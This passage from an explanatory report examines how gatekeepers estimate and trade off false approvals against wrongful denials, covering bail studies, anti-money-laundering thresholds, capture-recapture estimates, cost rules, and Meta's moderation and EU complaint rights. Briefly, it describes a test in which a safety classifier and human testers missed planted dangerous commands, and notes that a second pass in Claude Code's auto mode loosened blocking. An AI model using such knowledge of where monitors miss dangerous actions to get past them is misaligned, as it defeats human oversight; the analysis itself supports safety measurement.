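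*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to real bail decisions. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers used several methods to deal with the missing outcomes, including one that relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

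That assumption fails if, for example, the strict judge works at night, when the police bring in different kinds of suspects. Some of the gap between the judges then comes from the cases. A court can check whether the judges' defendants have similar ages, charges and records, but it can't check for differences that nobody wrote down.

The estimate of 60 also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases. But the two judges may worry about different things, and each may jail some people the other would release. The 60 is then a net difference between two overlapping groups and no longer describes the 200 extra releases. Judges may also have aims that the data leave out. A judge who cares mainly about preventing violence will look bad in a study that counts missed court dates.

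The method also needs judges to disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no lenient decisions to learn from. The paper suggests adding the experts' shared judgement to the data as if it were the true outcome, when there is good reason to think they agree because of their expertise. If they instead share a prejudice, this would build it into the software.

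Statisticians are still improving these methods. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replaces some of the rules of thumb with more rigorous estimates. They demonstrated these estimates on real criminal justice data.

An automated gatekeeper that applies one threshold to everyone has no strict and lenient versions to compare. The operator could create them by sending a small random share of cases through a looser threshold. This would let in some extra bad cases, such as fraudulent payments that a shop's screen would normally decline. The operator would still need to be able to see what happens to the people it approves.

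### Payments just under the alert line

Banks use software to watch for money laundering. If a payment scores above a threshold, the software raises an alert and an investigator looks into it. Otherwise the payment normally goes through without anyone examining it. A New York regulation that took effect in 2017 requires banks under the state's supervision to keep checking whether their thresholds are still suitable, though it doesn't prescribe a particular test.

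In one common test, investigators examine a sample of payments that scored just under the alert threshold. This involves reviewing some approvals, but only those in a narrow band. Suppose a bank raises alerts at a score of 80, and 5,000 of its payments score between 70 and 80. Investigators examine 250 of these at random and find that 10, or 4%, deserved an alert, which suggests that the whole band contains about 200 such payments. If the bank thinks that is too many, it can lower the threshold to 70 and accept 5,000 more alerts.

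But the bank may also have a million payments that scored below 70. If 0.1% of them deserved an alert, there would be another 1,000 errors, five times as many as in the band, and the test would find none of them. The method is a good guide to where to put the threshold, but it measures the total number of errors only if nearly all of them are close to the threshold.

That will be true if the software recognises most kinds of money laundering and is merely unsure about some payments. It will be false if criminals have found a pattern that the software doesn't recognise, because their payments will then get low scores. Criminals who know roughly where the line is can also stay well below it. A bank could therefore find no errors in the band and be reassured, even though its worst errors are among payments with scores outside it.

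The test would work well at the invented permit office because most of the false approvals there scored close to the threshold. But the office could confirm this only by auditing the approvals that looked safer.

### Two detectors and the errors they share

The method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake can also be used to estimate how many bad approvals an office has made. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the fraction of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

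Suppose two detectors search the same set of approvals. One might be a team that follows up tip-offs and the other a program that compares applications with tax records. The first finds 60 bad approvals, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second detector has found 20 of the first one's 60, or a third. If it finds a third of all bad approvals, its 50 finds imply a total of 150:

estimated total = (first detector's finds × second detector's finds) / finds in common = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

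Together the detectors found 90 different cases, so about 60 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from about 110 to 190 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to find a case the first missed as one the first found. In practice, some bad approvals are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are really 150, 75 involving crude forgeries and 75 involving careful ones. The first detector finds 60 of the crude forgeries and the second finds 50, but neither can detect a careful one. Even if chance alone decides which crude forgeries each detector finds, they will have about 40 in common. The estimated total is then 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, half the true number. Since the detectors found 70 between them, the office would conclude that only five bad approvals remained, when there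 were 80.

Anthropic's test with planted commands provides real data for checking the formula, because the true number of dangerous commands was known to be 1,053. The classifier stopped 937 of them and the human testers stopped about 143, with about 137 in common. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 978. That is only 7% too low, but it implies that both missed about 35 commands, when the actual number was 110. The estimate is too low because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and two AI models could easily have even more misses in common.

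Detectors that specialise in different things cause the opposite problem. If one looks only for forged bank statements and the other only for invented employers, they will have few finds in common and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also inflate it. Suppose 10 of the first detector's 60 finds and 10 of the second's 50 were sound approvals, and none were on both lists. The correct estimate would be 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 instead of 150. Someone therefore has to confirm every find before using the formula.

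### The five methods compared

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | False-accept rate for the kind of case planted | The fakes resemble real bad cases | Real cases are easier or harder to spot |
| Later outcomes | False approvals that come to light | Bad approvals surface, and good ones don't turn bad later | People hide the outcome, or circumstances change after approval |
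| Strict and lenient officers | What some refused cases would have done | Near-random assignment and known outcomes for approvals | Officers receive different cases, or all refuse the same ones |
| Below-threshold testing | Errors just under the alert line | Most errors score close to the line | Unfamiliar kinds of fraud get low scores |
| Two detectors | Total number of false approvals | The detectors are independent and every find is real | Both miss the same cases, so the total is too low |

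## What does it cost to reduce errors of leniency?

An office that has estimated its false-accept rate still has to decide whether lowering it is worthwhile. With the same evidence and staff, it can usually stop more bad cases only by stopping more good ones too. A simple rule gives the point at which extra strictness does more harm than good, but that point depends on whose losses the office counts.

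### The cost rule

Let *A* be the cost of a false approval, *D* the cost of a wrongful denial and *p* the probability that a particular case is bad. If the office approves the case, its expected loss is *pA*. If it stops the case, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. Stopping is better when *pA* is larger than (1 − *p*)*D*, which gives the same formula as for Meta's advertisers:

*p* > *D* / (*A* + *D*)

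*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula for the threshold that also counts the gains and losses from correct decisions. If a false approval does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful denial, the threshold for denial is 1/51, or about 2%. An example from scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, treats approving a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one, which puts the threshold at about 17%.

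A 2% threshold is stricter than it sounds. At the invented permit office, 2% of applicants are ineligible. If a false approval did 50 times as much harm as a false refusal, an office that knew nothing else about its applicants would do slightly better to refuse them all than to approve them all.

The office already has a gate, and only 0.62% of its approvals are wrong. But 5% of the 10,000 approvals closest to the gate's cutoff are wrong, so under the rule the office should deny all 10,000. Its false-accept rate would fall from 30% to 5%, and its wrongful-denial rate would rise from 2% to about 12%, because it would deny permits to 9,500 eligible people. If a false approval did only ten times as much harm as a wrongful denial, the office should keep approving these cases, because it should then deny a group only if more than about 9% of its approvals were wrong.

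The harm from an error can also vary from case to case. With card fraud, the loss depends on the size of the payment. If wrongly declining a customer costs a shop $10, the shop should decline a $40 payment when the chance of fraud is above 20%, but a $990 payment when it is above 1%.

Many gatekeepers can also check a doubtful case more closely. Suppose a check costs *c* and always reveals the truth. The office should then approve a case if *p* is below *c*/*A*, refuse it if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*D*, and check it otherwise. If a check costs a tenth as much as a wrongful denial, and a false approval costs 50 times as much as a wrongful denial, the office should approve cases where *p* is below 0.2%, refuse those where it is above 90%, and check the rest. Checking the 10,000 doubtful approvals would cost as much as 1,000 wrongful denials, compared with 9,500 for stopping them all. The saving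 would be smaller in practice because real checks miss things and applicants have to wait for them.

### Whose costs count?

Under the rule, a gatekeeper that loses nothing from false approvals has an *A* of zero and should approve everyone, while one that loses nothing from wrongful denials should refuse everyone. A manager who enters only the organisation's own losses can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still do a lot of harm to other people.

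Counting everyone's losses doesn't show who bears them. By stopping the 10,000 doubtful cases, the permit office would withhold permits from 9,500 eligible people to keep out 500 ineligible ones. Total harm might fall, but those 9,500 people might get none of the benefit. As Australia's Robodebt scheme showed, a search for false approvals can harm people who are poor and have done nothing wrong.

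Nobody can say with much confidence how many wrongly refused visitors are as bad as one overstayer, but every threshold implies an answer. Setting a gate to stop cases with an estimated risk above 20% means treating a false approval as four times as bad as a wrongful denial. If the operator published that ratio, the people on both sides of the decision could at least dispute it.

### Screens in sequence and in parallel

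An organisation can also change its error rates by adding a second reviewer. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can approve projects independently, so one person may approve a project that another has rejected.

Suppose the permit office has two screens, each with a false-accept rate of 30% and a wrongful-denial rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, an ineligible applicant has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of getting through, and an eligible one has a 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% chance. If either may approve, an ineligible applicant is denied only if both screens reject them, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

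| Arrangement | False-accept rate | Wrongful-denial rate | Ineligible people approved | Eligible people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 30% | 2% | 600 | 1,960 |
| Both must approve | 9% | 3.96% | 180 | 3,881 |
| Either may approve | 51% | 0.04% | 1,020 | 39 |

Compared with using one screen, requiring both screens to approve prevents 420 false approvals but causes about 1,921 more wrongful denials. Letting either screen approve has the opposite effects, in the same amounts. The office should therefore require both approvals if a false approval is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a wrongful denial, and accept either one if it is less than that.

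This comparison leaves out the work of reviewing cases. The second screen has to examine all 96,640 cases that the first one approved under the stricter arrangement, compared with only the 3,360 that the first one stopped under the lenient arrangement. If a false approval is 50 times as bad as a wrongful denial, the stricter arrangement is worthwhile only if the burden of each extra review is less than about a fifth of the harm of a wrongful denial.

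A right of appeal for refused applicants works like a second screen in parallel, because an applicant needs only one favourable decision. It adds little work, since only refused applicants can use it, and it corrects unjust refusals. But an organisation that adds appeals without also checking approvals becomes more lenient, because some ineligible applicants will win their appeals. The second pass in Claude Code's auto mode, which reconsiders only blocked commands, had this effect.

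Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cost of evaluation and asked how many members of a committee should have to agree. A committee can reduce both kinds of error at once. If three independent screens like those at the permit office decided by majority vote, the false-accept rate would be 21.6% and the wrongful-denial rate about 0.1%. All these gains shrink if the screens make the same mistakes, as AI judges often do.

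### What happened when Meta removed less?

Meta provides a rare public record of a large gatekeeper changing its thresholds, though the change made its system more lenient. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. In January 2025 it said it would focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for other violations.

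Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that Meta switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For the person who posted, these layers are like screens in parallel, because the post stays up if any one of them clears it.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By its next report, they had fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that enforces less will automatically make fewer mistakes. If Meta had cancelled half its removals at random, its mistakes would also have halved, even though its judgement had not improved.

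Meta later began to publish a measure without this flaw, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But Meta estimates precision from a sample of removed content, so it doesn't measure what Meta wrongly left up.

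Meta uses prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking its rules. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that staff label a sample of content that users have seen, whether or not anyone had detected or reported it. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Prevalence is therefore close to the share of approvals that were errors, weighted by views, although it also counts posts that Meta later removed. It is not a false-accept rate, because Meta doesn't compare the views of violating content with the harm it prevented.

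Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
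| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first increase is only two or three extra views in every 10,000, but that is a rise of roughly 30% to 50%. The best evidence that the new policy had a downside comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes a further rise that quarter to the changes made to reduce mistakes. A company has little reason to invent such an admission.

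The policy cannot be blamed for the whole threefold increase since 2024. Meta changed how it labels samples in the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. Figures from before and after these changes are not strictly comparable.

The prevalence of other kinds of content changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, after Meta used language models to find content it had been missing. Meta publishes prevalence for only five of about 16 policy areas on Facebook, according to Kieran Maynard's *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a dataset built from the company's reports.

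SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, makes the more basic criticism that Meta also narrowed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, so some posts that would once have counted as violations no longer do. Prevalence could stay level while users saw more of what the old rules banned. This is a strong objection for hate speech, and Meta could answer it by labelling one sample under both sets of rules. SMEX also argues that prevalence looks low because Meta now detects less. This is mistaken, because the sample used to measure prevalence includes posts that Meta never detected.

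People whom Meta's new leniency would harm say they have noticed it. UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, which campaign for women's and LGBTQ+ rights, surveyed about 7,000 active users and reported a surge in harmful content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025). Users' impressions can't replace a random sample of posts, and the groups asked Meta to hire an independent body to measure the change, according to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*.

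The digital rights group EFF complained that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech in particular. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the changes for supporting free expression. The two sides disagree mainly about the sizes of *A* and *D*, and measuring prevalence cannot settle that disagreement.

Meta's figures also don't show how many more mistaken removals come with fewer missed violations, because Meta counts mistaken removals in posts and missed violations in views. The tradeoff isn't fixed, since a better gatekeeper can reduce both errors, while a new threshold reduces one and increases the other. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

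### Remedies that don't stop more people

A random check after an approval doesn't have to delay or refuse anyone who deserved to get through. It corrects few errors directly, but it helps measure the rest and deters cheats. It can also keep a model up to date, as it did in one of the simulated customs services.

Meta's sample of views provides some evidence from practice. After the sample showed the rise in graphic violence, Meta improved its enforcement guidance and later adjusted its automated detection. Prevalence fell in the last quarter of 2025. If Meta had looked only at mistaken removals, it would have seen improvement and missed the rise in graphic violence.

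Since early 2025, Meta has also used language models to remove some posts from the human review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. These posts deserve their own random checks. Meta's sample of views will include some of them, but the published prevalence figures don't separate them from the rest.

Another remedy is to make approvals provisional or revocable, which lowers the cost of a mistake. If the office discovers a false approval in time with probability *m*, and can then prevent a share *r* of the harm, the cost of a false approval falls from *A* to

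*A* × (1 − *mr*)

Suppose a false approval is 50 times as harmful as a wrongful denial, and the office discovers 60% of false approvals in time to prevent 80% of the harm from each. The expected harm of a false approval then falls to 26 times that of a wrongful denial, and the probability of error at which the office should stop a case rises from about 2% to 3.7%. The office can safely approve more people because it can correct some of its mistakes later.

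The power to revoke is useless if nobody looks for mistakes, which makes *m* zero, or if nobody uses the power, as with Canada's 800 fraudulently obtained study permits. Revocability also burdens honest people, who may hesitate to move house or hire staff if they could lose their permit. No controlled study seems to have compared provisional and final approvals by an AI gatekeeper.

Starting with a low limit and raising it with experience caps the damage from a new approval. Suppose an online marketplace loses $10 when it turns away an honest seller, and a fraudulent seller can steal as much as the sales limit. With a limit of $1,000, the marketplace should refuse anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is above about 1%. With a starting limit of $100, it can accept anyone whose chance is below about 9% and raise the limit later.

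Limits on newcomers slow the growth of honest ones, and patient criminals can wait until the limits loosen. ShadyPanda's browser extensions behaved well for years before they turned malicious, so a limit based only on age or popularity would have loosened by then. Evidence on how well such limits work for AI gatekeepers is lacking.

Monitoring can catch changes in what a person or product does after approval, if the monitors look at current behavior and the results reach whoever makes the next decision. But Britain's enforcement teams did not routinely pass on what they knew about overstayers.

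Operators often judge monitoring by what it catches, which is a poor measure. Meta says that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but neither figure accounts for the scam ads it missed.

### A right to complain about an approval

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives people harmed by an approval a right to object. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must tell them what it decided. If the platform leaves the content up, Article 20 lets them complain (Council of the EU, 2022). They have at least six months to do so, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.

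The same article also protects people whose posts a platform removes, so complaints can be about posts taken down as well as posts left up. A gatekeeper who fears complaints then has less reason to approve everything, even without a large programme of random checks.

The two sides still don't have equal rights. A platform must give a statement of reasons to the person whose post it removes, but the law doesn't expressly require one for the person whose notice it rejects. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, argues that courts should read such a duty into Article 16, because people can hardly appeal an unexplained decision. Articles 20 and 21 also exempt most small platforms.

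Some complainants will be mistaken or malicious. Husovec notes that under the earlier law platforms had to treat careful and reckless notices alike, which rewarded people for sending a lot of them. The Act gives platforms some way to tell which complainants to believe, because it prioritises notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have recognised for accurate work.

Under Article 21, a complainant can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. If the platform loses, it must pay the body's fees and the complainant's reasonable expenses, which makes leniency a little more expensive.

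One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026).

The 70% is an error rate for contested decisions. People are more likely to contest bad decisions, so it is a poor measure of how often platforms miss hate speech in general. The centre overturned 83% of disputed TikTok decisions, but MyJoyOnline wrongly reported that 83% of potential hate speech on TikTok "was not taken down". Of the four platforms reported, YouTube had the lowest share of disputed decisions overturned, at 58%.

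The centre's decisions may also have had little effect. RTÉ reports that the centre still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. Users can have trouble even reporting content. In October 2025 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a provisional finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge decisions.

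*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally during the Act's first two years. That total combines removals, suspensions and other decisions, so we can't tell from it how many complaints about lenient decisions succeeded.

Meta had already created a similar right for its own users. The Oversight Board at first heard appeals only from people who wanted their own content restored. Since April 2021 it has also heard appeals from people who want someone else's content removed, once they have exhausted Meta's own process. If several people report the same post, the Board combines their appeals into one case. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, but it can hear only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. It can therefore correct Meta's rules more easily than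 it can reduce Meta's error rate.

Complaint rights of this kind suit social media because other users can see the posts the gatekeeper let through. A visa file or a loan application is confidential, so people harmed by a false approval may never learn that there was a decision to contest.
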